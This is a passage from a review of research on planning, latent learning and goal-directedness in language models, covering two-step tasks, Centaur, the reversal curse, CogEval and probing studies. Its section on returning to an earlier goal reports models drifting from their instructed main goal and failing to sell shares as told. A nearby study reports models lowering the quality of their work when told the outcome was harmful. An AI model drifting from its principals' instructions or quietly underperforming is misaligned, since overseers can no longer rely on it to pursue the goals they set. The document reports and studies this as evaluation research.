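The simplified task from earlier sections shows why. The table gives the probability of repeating the first choice when all values were equal before the last trial. As before, *w* is the weight on planning, and the first two learners have a β of 5. The last two always choose the option with the higher value.

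| Previous trial | *w* = 1, some randomness | *w* = 0.8, some randomness | *w* = 0.8, no randomness | *w* = 0.6, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 62% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare transition, win | 38% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Common transition, no win | 38% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare transition, no win | 62% | 54% | 100% | 0% |

Both learners mix model-based and model-free control, but without randomness the one with a *w* of 0.8 looks like a perfect planner and the one with a *w* of 0.6 looks purely model-free. The learner with a *w* of 0.8 also shows a far stronger interaction than the pure planner whose choices are partly random. Over a longer run the pattern would be less extreme, because the values would not be equal before every trial, but more consistent choices would still raise the score.

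GPT-4 could score higher than people because it chose more consistently, even if it did not plan more. Researchers could check this by reading the probability a model assigns to each ship instead of recording only its answer. Binz and Schulz did this with GPT-3 for a set of gambles, though not for the two-step task.

### Shortcuts in the prompt

The prompt in *CogBench* does not mention the 70% probability, but it names each ship after its usual destination, so the model does not have to discover where the ships go. The model could also make the same choices as a planner by matching words, choosing the ship whose name contains the planet where treasures last appeared and avoiding the one named after the planet where junk last appeared.

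Suppose the model boards the ship that usually goes to Y, but a rare transition takes it to X. If it finds treasure there, the rule selects the ship that usually goes to X. If it finds junk, the rule selects the same ship again. A planner would make the same choice in both cases, and the rule also matches the planner after common transitions.

We can't tell from these choices whether the model considered where the ship would go or just repeated the name of a planet. A person who used the knowledge that a ship to X usually goes to X might be planning, since that is knowledge of a transition. Giving the ships names unrelated to the planets would help distinguish the two. A version of the task with magic carpets does this, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh that quote its prompt. The carpets are named with letters and land on mountains named after colors.

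A language model may also know about the task from its training. Psychologists have written about the two-step task since 2011, often explaining what a planner should do after a rare win. Binz and Schulz found signs that GPT-3 relied on familiar material in another well-known puzzle, in which the solver chooses which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 answered correctly when the experimenters listed the cards in the usual order, but incorrectly when they changed the order.

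Both studies guarded against this mainly by using a program to generate the transitions and rewards at random. A model could not have memorized the correct choices for a particular run, but it could still have learned the general rule for responding to rare transitions, which works in every run.

A run of only 20 rounds leaves a model little time to learn by trial and error that the last result is a useful cue. In an animal, early planner-like choices would therefore be evidence against the explanation that it had learned to use this cue. They are weaker evidence in a language model, because it may have learned the rule before the run began. Each run also contains only about six rare transitions that are followed by another choice, so researchers have to combine many runs to see a pattern.

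Both studies analyzed only the effect of the previous round, so they could not distinguish a planner from a learner that uses the last result as a cue. Analyzing earlier rounds might have revealed the difference. The studies also did not compare the models' choices with those predicted by hidden-state inference. The results show that some language models respond to rare transitions as a planner would, but not how they do it.

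### Error signals inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors inside Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. These are the prediction errors that Q-learning uses to correct its stored values.

One version of the two-step task had no rare transitions. Going left always led to an apple and going right to an orange, and neither fruit gave a reward. A second choice between left and right then earned a fixed number of points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes each, and the experimenters chose at random for the first seven episodes of each run to help it explore. Llama often found the best route, but a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

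Q-learning described Llama's choices better than a learner that used only immediate rewards or one that repeated its most frequent choices. Llama therefore seemed to take later rewards into account, but a planner would do so too, and the comparison did not include one. The task also had no rare transitions, so the usual test of planning was impossible. The Q-learner differed from the simplest kind by averaging its errors over the last four moves, which gave it some of the benefits of replay.

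The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activity of a larger one as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, correlated with the Q-learner's prediction errors at 0.58. It rose or fell sharply when Llama received an unexpected reward or arrived somewhere unexpected.

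Switching off this feature made Llama perform worse and behave less like a Q-learner. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same layer did not make it behave less like a Q-learner. The first feature thus seems to affect Llama's choices, though its correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's errors means that the two share only about a third of their variation.

Prediction errors in Llama don't establish that it is model-free, because the same kind of error can train a successor representation. Demircan and colleagues found evidence of such a representation when they gave Llama a long sequence of words and asked it to predict the next one. The words came from a random walk through a network of 15 linked items in three groups, with no rewards. Llama's features correlated more strongly with a successor representation (maximum 0.62) than with a table of one-step transitions (maximum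 0.49). When the researchers switched off the feature that best matched the prediction errors, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy was 25%, because each item had four neighbors.

A language model could therefore contain signals usually associated with model-free learning and still make choices that pass a test of planning. In the brain scans from Daw and colleagues' original experiment, activity in one region reflected both kinds of value, which suggests a similar overlap in people. It is safest to use "model-based" only to describe a language model's choices in a particular task, unless researchers have also examined how the model makes them.

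In another experiment, Llama read the moves and rewards of a Q-learning agent in a five-by-five grid and predicted the agent's next move. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, and it again had features that resembled prediction errors. These features could reflect what Llama had inferred about the agent rather than how Llama makes its own decisions.

### Predicting people's choices

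Researchers can also use a language model to predict a person's choices. A language model that does this well may predict a model-free choice for one person and a model-based choice for another, regardless of what it would choose itself.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these to predict the participants' responses, but not the instructions around them.

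Psych-101 included two-step experiments with spaceships but none with magic carpets. The researchers tested whether Centaur could handle a new story by having it predict people's choices in Feher da Silva and Hare's magic-carpet experiment. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. The last column of the table shows each average score as a probability.

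| Predictor | Average score | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between two options | 0.69 | 50% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Cognitive model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |

Centaur clearly made the best predictions, but the cognitive model had a disadvantage. The researchers used one set of parameters for everyone, fitted to an experiment with spaceships. If people plan more in the carpet version, as Feher da Silva and Hare's results suggest, the model's weight on planning would have been wrong for many of them. Centaur could adjust to each person because its prompt contained everything that person had done so far. A fairer comparison would let the cognitive model adjust to each person too.

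The score also covers both choices in each round, so Centaur could have gained much of its advantage by predicting which lamp people would rub on the mountain, a choice that does not test planning.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play the task by feeding its own choices back into the prompt. Some runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based, and others mixed, much as they do among people. This is a harder test than predicting one choice at a time, because mistakes can build up. But Centaur had learned to imitate people in similar experiments, so a model-based run shows that it can reproduce such behavior, not necessarily that it plans.

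### What the critics tested

A prompt for Centaur contains the task instructions and a record of what the participant did. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed crucial task information in three ways, and Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. Some of its success must therefore come from patterns in the record of choices, such as a person's tendency to repeat the same response, rather than from understanding the instructions.

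The result counts most strongly against the idea that accurate prediction proves Centaur has understood the task. It does not show that Centaur ignores instructions when it has them. In the two-step task, the record also shows where each choice tends to lead, so a good learner could work out the structure without any explanation.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether other systems could match Centaur on two-step data. They used language models without special training on the task and added a description of its structure, retrieved from a store of documents, to the prompt. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A language model can therefore reach such a fit without extra training on millions of human choices. But because the comparison models were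 also language models, the result does not show that a very different kind of mechanism would predict equally well.

Da Pelo and colleagues also challenge the evidence from brain scans. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of 94 people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without task-specific training can also match brain activity closely. They add that such a match may arise because the model and the person are responding to the same events. For example, a win changes both the person's brain activity and the text the model reads.

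Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's behavior by the theory that explains similar behavior in people, without checking that the mechanisms are alike. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) similarly object that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. When Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur outside its usual range, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

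Centaur's developers can accept part of this criticism. The version published in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), calls a model that predicts behavior in many settings a first step toward a unified theory. Orr and colleagues consider this more modest than the preprint's claim. Even the preprint left it to future research to turn Centaur into a theory.

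It also gave an example of how that might work, using an experiment in which people chose between products with several expert ratings. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple strategy did not, then changed the strategy to account for them. The revised strategy fitted the data about as well as Centaur and has a formula that people can read. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to the two-step task, using language models to propose explicit models of people's choices. Researchers can then work out what such a model predicts when a reward or transition changes, and test that prediction on people.

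## Latent learning and changed goals in networks and language models

In the two-step task, the prompt contains all the information a language model needs. But most of a language model's knowledge comes from training and is stored in its weights. Latent learning experiments tested whether rats could use what they had learned about a maze once it became useful, and researchers can test the same thing for facts stored in a network's weights.

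Berglund and colleagues (2024) described a well-known failure called the reversal curse. A language model trained on "X is Y's son" often cannot later infer that Y is X's parent, although it does so easily when the sentence is in its prompt. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) regard this as a failure of latent learning. They claim that when training changes a network's weights, the network learns little beyond what its current task requires. It may then be unable to apply the same information to a different task, unless the new question cues that information directly or by association.

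### Four ways to ask about one fact

Suppose a network trains on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?" The table shows how Lampinen and colleagues expect it to perform on this question and on the reversed one.

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: "Who did Plato teach?" | Correct | Correct |
| Reversed: "Who taught Aristotle?" | Correct | Usually wrong |

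The three correct answers rule out simpler explanations for the wrong one. The network has learned the fact, since it can answer the forward question without the sentence in its input. It can also reverse a relation, since it does so when the sentence is in its input.

More generally, let x be a text, t a question about it, and f(x,t) the correct answer. Training a network on all three teaches it to give f(x,t), often even when x is missing. According to Lampinen and colleagues, this training does not usually teach the network to give f(x,t′), the answer to a different question t′ about the same text. They expect the same even if the network has learned to answer t′ about other texts.

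### Codebooks and reversed facts

Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch so they could control exactly what the networks had seen. In one experiment, the networks learned 4,096 codebooks, each assigning an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The training data included the full definition of every codebook and messages encoded with it. Some of these messages came with the definition and some did not.

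For some codebooks, the researchers left a few symbols out of all the encoded messages. For example, a definition might map A to 7, B to 3 and C to 9, while the messages contained only A and B. After training, the network could reproduce the whole definition and encode new messages made of A and B. It could also encode C when the definition was in its prompt, but without the definition there, its accuracy on C was close to zero.

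The second experiment used 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". The network trained on 20,000 facts in the forward direction and on the reversals of 19,800 (99%) of them. It almost never got the remaining 200 reversals right.

These two failures may need different remedies. In the codebook test, the network had to produce the encoded message immediately. If it could first write out the memorized definition, it would have that definition in its context and could probably encode C. Writing first may help less with a reversed fact, because the name "Aristotle" does not necessarily lead the network to recall a sentence that begins with "Plato".

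### Bringing the right experience back

People can sometimes solve such problems by remembering a particular event, such as reading that Plato taught Aristotle. Memory for particular events, called episodic memory, depends partly on the hippocampus. Lampinen and colleagues note that damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments but not others.

A second set of networks received earlier training documents in context, during both training and testing, as a simple substitute for episodic memory. At least one of these documents contained the relevant information, and most experiments also included irrelevant ones. These networks did very well on the codebook and reversal tests that the first networks had failed.

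This was an "oracle" retrieval system, in which the experimenters used their knowledge of the task to make sure a relevant document was included. The experiments therefore show how much a network can gain from the right memory, but not whether it could find that memory itself. A practical system would have to search a large store for a document whose relevance may not be obvious from the question.

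Retrieval also gives a network more text to process, which might have helped on its own. To check this, the researchers trained networks without retrieval on much more text at each step, but these networks still failed the codebook and reversal tests. Networks that received only irrelevant documents did not improve on the reversal test either. The benefit therefore came from the content of the retrieved documents.

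A network also has to learn how to use a document in its context. In the original reversal experiment, one-eighth of the training examples showed a fact and its reverse together. Without these examples, a network with oracle retrieval answered only about 12% of the test questions correctly. In the codebook experiment, accuracy without the comparable examples was about 6%. These networks had the necessary information in their context, but little training in using one part of a text to complete another. The retrieved documents may have provided some of this training, which could explain why accuracy did not fall to zero.

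Retrieval helped less in a third experiment, which used more natural text about categories and their properties. When the text contained strong associations, even the networks without retrieval could answer many new questions. For example, a network trained on text about many winged birds may predict that eagles have wings, even if that fact was not in the text. When the researchers weakened these associations, both kinds of network did worse, and retrieval gave a clearer but still limited advantage.

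### Objects the agent only passed

Lampinen and colleagues also built a test closer to the original rat experiments. An agent moved through mazes that each contained 20 objects, and it could see only the five-by-five square of spaces around it. In each maze, 15 of the objects served as goals during training. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them. An object might be a goal in one maze and not in another. In the test, the agent had to find the objects it had only passed.

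In one version, the agents learned by reinforcement learning from images, and in the other, they learned to imitate the best routes through mazes drawn in text characters. The reinforcement-learning agents also had to reconstruct what they saw, so they could not learn to ignore the objects they didn't need.

Retrieving earlier episodes helped in both versions, but the agents still reached these five objects much less often than the objects they had trained to find. An agent that remembers seeing a red sphere still has to work out a route to it from somewhere else and carry out a long series of moves. Agents without retrieval also had some success, because an agent can find an object just by searching the maze.

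The gains also depended on favorable conditions. In the text version, the researchers had to retrieve routes that began at or near the agent's current starting point, which left the agent less to work out. In the image version, retrieval was not enough when the agents trained on 100 mazes instead of 3,072, or when each training episode had only one goal.

Lampinen and colleagues describe latent learning as a key gap between natural and artificial intelligence. The maze test supports this comparison only weakly because it included no animals. Its agents always had another goal when they passed the five objects, so they most resemble the hungry or thirsty rats that ran past a reward they did not need. Most experiments with those rats found no latent learning.

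Developers can also generate reversed facts in advance and train the network on them, instead of relying on retrieval. This resembles replay, whereas retrieval leaves the work until the question arrives. Lampinen and colleagues point out that preparing in advance avoids the need to find the right memory later, but requires developers to guess which questions will matter.

### Facts from separate documents

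In some experiments, language models have combined facts from different training documents. In a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues, one document described a chatbot called Pangolin that answers in German, and another named a company called Latent AI as Pangolin's maker. When the researchers asked the model to respond as Latent's AI, it could answer in German, although no single document linked Latent to German. Cook and colleagues found that models trained on a function's code could later predict what the function would return.

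Lampinen and colleagues reply that association may be enough in the first case, since "Latent" may cue "Pangolin", which may cue "German". They add that success rates in these studies are usually low.

This reply is plausible, but it makes Lampinen and colleagues' claim harder to test. If a model passes, a defender can always suggest that some association in the training data or the prompt revealed the answer. A fair test would measure the associations beforehand and use them to predict which questions the model will get right. Lampinen and colleagues accept that researchers still need to find the boundary between the two kinds of result, and suspect that it depends partly on how varied the training data are. Their networks were also far smaller than today's language models and trained on much narrower material. Their results therefore support the limited conclusion that a network may have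 a fact in its weights and still be unable to use it for a new purpose.

### Changed rooms in a prompt

If language models use information in their prompts more flexibly, we might expect them to do well on revaluation tests written as text. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) gave such tests to GPT-4 and other models of the time in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. CogEval is their general procedure for testing a mental ability with many variations of a task.

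One of their prompts used the same structure as the six-state task in the earlier section on revaluation. A lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains $50, so the model should choose room 2. In the reward test, the prompt then described entering room 5 from room 3 and finding $100 there. In the transition test, room 3 led instead to room 6, and room 4 to room 5. Both changes made room 1 the better choice from the lobby.

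Other prompts added a shortcut or blocked the usual route. The researchers also varied the layout and replaced rooms with people or objects. The table shows average scores for two of the models, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Finding a goal three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Choosing the most rewarding route, before any change | 0.58 | 0.66 |
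| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Detour without teleportation | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Neither model showed the large gap between reward and transition revaluation that a successor representation would produce. But GPT-4 did no better before the rewards changed than afterward, so a wrong answer after the change could come from misunderstanding the original layout instead of failing to update. Experimenters can separate these problems by checking that the model prefers the correct room before the change and analyzing only the runs in which it does.

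GPT-4 could usually list which rooms were connected, but in layouts with several dense clusters it invented connections, took needlessly long routes or went in circles. When it had to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed in all 30 runs at a temperature of zero and succeeded in at most 10% at higher temperatures. More than 20% of its four-step plans contained a step that did not exist. Momennejad and colleagues report in their supplementary material that describing a standard search method in the prompt helped in some cases but not consistently.

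They concluded that the models had no general ability to plan. They thought the models did better on simple layouts because the prompt listed every complete route, so a model only had to change one step in one of them. In the clustered layouts, the prompt gave only single connections, and the model had to assemble the route itself.

The CogEval study had no human comparison group for the written tasks. People in the original experiments learned the layout gradually and took the test only after showing that they had learned it, whereas the language models were given a description once. Researchers do not appear to have repeated CogEval on newer models, so its scores apply to the models of 2023 and are little guide to current ones. A repeat would need new prompts, because the originals have been public since 2023 and may be in later training data.

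The nearest recent evidence comes from Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They told 11 models two facts, such as "Alice has a daughter Beth" and "Beth has a daughter Carol", and asked about a relationship the facts implied. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters reliably answered correctly in most of the 14 settings. They still did so when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so familiar associations between names cannot explain their success.

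Qin and colleagues then tested how the models stored these facts. They replaced a model's internal activity for "Beth", as it processed the sentences about Alice's family, with its activity for "Eve" from a prompt about another family. The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, which suggests that it represented Beth's place in the family separately from her name. Other experiments indicated that the models mostly stored single links and combined them when a question required it, similar to how a planner uses its knowledge of transitions. However, the main task had only two links and no rewards, and none of the facts changed, so it does not show how these models would do on CogEval's harder problems.

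### Looking for a devaluation test

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have put a language model through all three steps of a devaluation test (learning by acting, devaluing the outcome separately from the action, and testing without the outcome), although several come close.

Bao and colleagues designed language-model characters with explicit habits, but a devaluation test would reveal little about them. The researchers collected 571 habits from studies of people, and a language model decides how strong each one is for a given character. Suppose a character has a coffee-making habit with a strength of 0.9 and no tea-making habit, and that goals have a weight of 0.7 and habits 0.3. If coffee's value for the current goal drops to 0.1 while tea's is 0.6, coffee scores 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 and tea scores 0.42, so the character switches to tea. If stress halves the weight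 on goals to 0.35 and raises the weight on habits to 0.65, coffee scores 0.62 and tea 0.21, so the character keeps making coffee. Both results follow from the formula, so they aren't evidence about whether language models form habits of their own.

### Returning to an earlier goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether a language model could return to its main goal after pursuing another for a long time. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. Its instructions made reducing carbon emissions the main goal, but required it to maximize profit first, until it met a condition such as managing more than $5 billion. By then, it had more than 95% of its portfolio in companies chosen for profit. It then had ten rounds of trading to return to the main goal.

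The researchers measured persistence with two scores. The first compared how much of its budget the model invested in low-emission companies with how much it invested when it had pursued that goal from the start. If it invested 60% instead of 80%, the score was 0.2. The second measured how far the model failed to sell the high-emission shares it already owned, despite instructions to sell them.

The longer the models had pursued profit, the less completely they returned to the main goal. GPT-4o mini had trouble after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested according to the main goal in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, and only occasionally kept shares it should have sold. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually bought the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

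This resembles the finding that extended practice makes rats less sensitive to devaluation. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with a long message that repeated one token (a unit of text that a model processes). The change generally had much less effect, so distance from the original instructions explains little. Then they filled the phase with meaningless replies attributed to the model. The more of these replies a model had seen, the worse it did, which suggests that models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier responses. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

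A tendency to copy one's earlier responses would resemble the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues proposed, which grow through repetition alone. But some models may have kept pursuing profit because they had taken it as their goal, in which case buying profitable shares would still be goal-directed, though directed at the wrong goal. In a version with added pressure to make money, the researchers asked each model at the end what its goal was, and GPT-4o mini named something other than its original goal in a large majority of runs.

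The experiment lacks the devaluation step, in which profit would become less valuable between learning and test, because the instructions describe both phases from the beginning. The model also has to check whether it has met the condition for switching, so it may keep pursuing profit only because it has not detected that the condition is met. It still receives new prices and portfolio updates during the test, whereas a rat in extinction gets no food. A better control would be a model that had traded for just as long but whose goal was still profit.

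All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer models, because it was too easy even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Preferences that did not improve the work

If an animal works for an outcome because it wants that outcome, it should work less for outcomes it wants less. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. Each model's choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted an average of 94% of its other choices.

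The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won a competition. For each comparison, the model did the same task once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two results without being told which outcome each was for.

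| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other results show that the models could vary the quality of their work on the same tasks and that the judges could detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model in other situations.

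The effect of harmful outcomes shows that models do not entirely ignore the promised consequences. But training may have taught them to hold back whenever a request mentions something harmful, without comparing outcomes. In the main test, many of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives, which could be reason enough to do good work. However, high-ranked outcomes did not improve the work compared with a prompt that promised nothing.

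This study lacks the learning step and the devaluation step. The models read that good work would lead to an outcome, but never learned this by working and seeing the outcome follow. The researchers also compared two outcomes that already differed in value, instead of lowering the value of one. A rat that presses a lever equally hard for two foods may still press less for one of them after that food has made the rat ill.

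The next table compares the three designs with a devaluation test.

| Design | Learns by acting? | Outcome changes value away from the action? | Test without feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogEval's reward revaluation | No, it reads a description | Yes | Yes |
| Goal switching | Yes | No, instructions announce a later change of goal | No |
| Preferences as incentives | No | No | Yes |

### How a full test might work

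An experiment by Han and colleagues could supply the missing learning step. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to move through a maze by exchanging text messages. One symbol in the maze brought a reward and another a penalty. Williams proposes, but does not run, a reward-learning test for language models in which the rewards later reverse. The reversal would not distinguish model-based from model-free control if the model met the new rewards through its own moves, because a model-free learner can also adjust to rewards it meets that way.

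For a devaluation test, an experimenter could train the model in a maze with two rewarded symbols, then make one worthless in a separate exercise with no maze. The model would then navigate the maze again without rewards. If it still headed for the worthless symbol as often as for the other, the experimenter would have to check that it had learned that the symbol had lost its value, for instance by offering it a direct choice between the two.

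The experimenter would also have to decide whether to put the change in the prompt or train it into the weights. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest the choice could affect the outcome. A model might avoid the symbol when the new value is in its prompt, yet keep heading for it when it has learned that value only through further training.

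## What behavior can and cannot show about mechanism

Every behavioral test has two limits, which the proposed devaluation test illustrates. If a language model avoided the worthless symbol from its first move, the result would rule out a simple model-free learner, but it would not establish that the model predicted where its moves would lead. If the model headed for the worthless symbol instead, it might still represent the symbol's loss of value.

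### Many ways to pass

A test records a finite number of choices, and many different systems could make all of them. Two systems that have made the same choices so far may differ on the next one. Even if they always make the same choices, they may work differently. For example, one could calculate each choice while the other looks it up in a list of the first system's results.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that behavior alone cannot define intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever a questioner types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would converse like a person, but Block held that the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who compiled the list.

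The usual objection to Block's argument, that the list would be impossibly large, does not defeat it, because a definition of intelligence should also hold for imaginary cases. But a researcher who wants to know how a real system works can ignore machines that nobody could build.

Whether a list is too large to store depends on the test. Each trial of the two-step task can end in four ways (screen X or Y, with or without a win), so the number of possible histories quadruples with every trial. A list of first choices for all 201 trials of Daw and colleagues' experiment would need about 10¹²⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The list for the 20 rounds that language models played would need about 370 billion entries, which would fit on an ordinary laptop at one bit each. A revaluation test with one decisive choice needs only two entries, one for the original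 and one for the changed layout.

A long test therefore rules out pure lookup, and any real system that passes must exploit some regularity in the task, but it does not have to plan. The learner that uses the last result as a cue in the two-step task stores only eight values, and its rule works as well on the thousandth trial as on the tenth. Experimenters have to vary the test as well as lengthen it to rule out compact strategies like this.

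### Knowledge that does not affect the choice

A system that fails a test may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have it and not use it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for unused knowledge in three language models: two sizes of Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

In one task, models moved toward a goal in a five-by-five grid. They could see only the four neighboring squares, but the prompt listed everything they had found so far. In the other, they searched a simulated shopping website for a product that matched a description. The models often did badly. In the grid, they reached the goal within 24 steps on 13% to 58% of maps, and they often moved back and forth without making progress.

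The researchers trained linear probes on the models' activity just before each choice. In the grid, the probe predicted how far from the goal each move would leave the model, given the obstacles found so far. In the shop, it predicted which of two products would lead to a better final score. The researchers estimated those scores by letting the model continue 40 times from each product. The table gives the range across the three models.

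| Task | Probe right, model wrong | Probe wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2–58.3% of states | 0.1–1.8% of states |
| Shopping | 39.8–43.9% of states | 8.3–12.7% of states |

Because a linear probe only calculates weighted sums, its success shows that the model's activity contains the information in an easily extracted form. It does not show that the model uses the information, or even that it has ranked the moves. The grid probe was trained on the correct answers for 1,200 maps, so it may have learned to combine facts that the model represented separately, such as the positions of the goal and the obstacles.

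Luo and colleagues compared the grid probe with a rule that measures distance while ignoring obstacles. The probe did better where the model had to take a detour, so it was not relying only on the direction of the goal. But only the probe was trained on the correct answers. A stronger comparison would use a second probe trained on the contents of the prompt, much as the Sokoban researchers used probes trained on the raw picture.

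To find out whether the information could affect choices, the researchers edited the models' activity. Edits in the direction that the probe used had small and inconsistent effects. Edits worked better, especially in later layers, when the researchers derived them from natural differences in activity, for example between two prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked. When they used such edits to favor the move that the probe indicated, success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model.

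These gains do not show that the models were about to use the information themselves, because the probe determined which move to favor. In the grid, the researchers also replaced impossible moves with the probe's highest-ranked legal move, which may account for part of the improvement. The models were fairly small and wrote little or no reasoning before acting, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's strongest agents.

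Researchers can also find unused abilities without looking inside a system, by testing each ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with a score they call goal-directedness:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to measure blocks with an inaccurate instrument, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Suppose towers built from random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it can, and they actually average 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

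Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements, although they estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task. However, combining several steps may be a separate ability, so a low score does not always mean that a model failed to use the abilities it had.

### What broad competence implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices must encode an accurate model of its environment. This theorem is the strongest argument for relying on behavior.

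The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees its current state fully and never chooses at random. It accepts goals with several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and goals it can achieve in more than one way. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps it contains.

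For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

An experimenter can then estimate any transition probability by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error is limited by

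|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has a probability of 70% and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 23 percentage points of the true probability at a depth of 10, 7 at a depth of 100, and 2 at 1,000.

The proof works by offering the agent pairs of bets. Suppose choosing A leads to X 70% of the time, and the agent will choose A ten times. With its first action, it has to bet on whether A will lead to X at most r times or more than r times. A perfect agent bets on "more than r" when r is 6 or lower and on "at most r" when r is 7 or higher. An experimenter who sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that the probability is between about 65% and 74%. More tries narrow this range. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

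The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next state. To reach state X on its next move, an agent has to know that action A is the best choice, but not whether A works 70% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses the best action.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments the agent cannot fully see, provided δ is below 0.5. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

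Even so, real agents may not be competent enough. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that chooses by its current state and goal alone will fall short on some sufficiently deep goal, whatever the value of δ. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent with 95% of the best possible chance of completing one step has only about 8% of the best possible chance of completing 50 in a row. The original theorem still holds because it sets a maximum depth, but that maximum also limits how accurate a model the theorem can guarantee.

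In practice, an agent may not have to meet the theorem's conditions for every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

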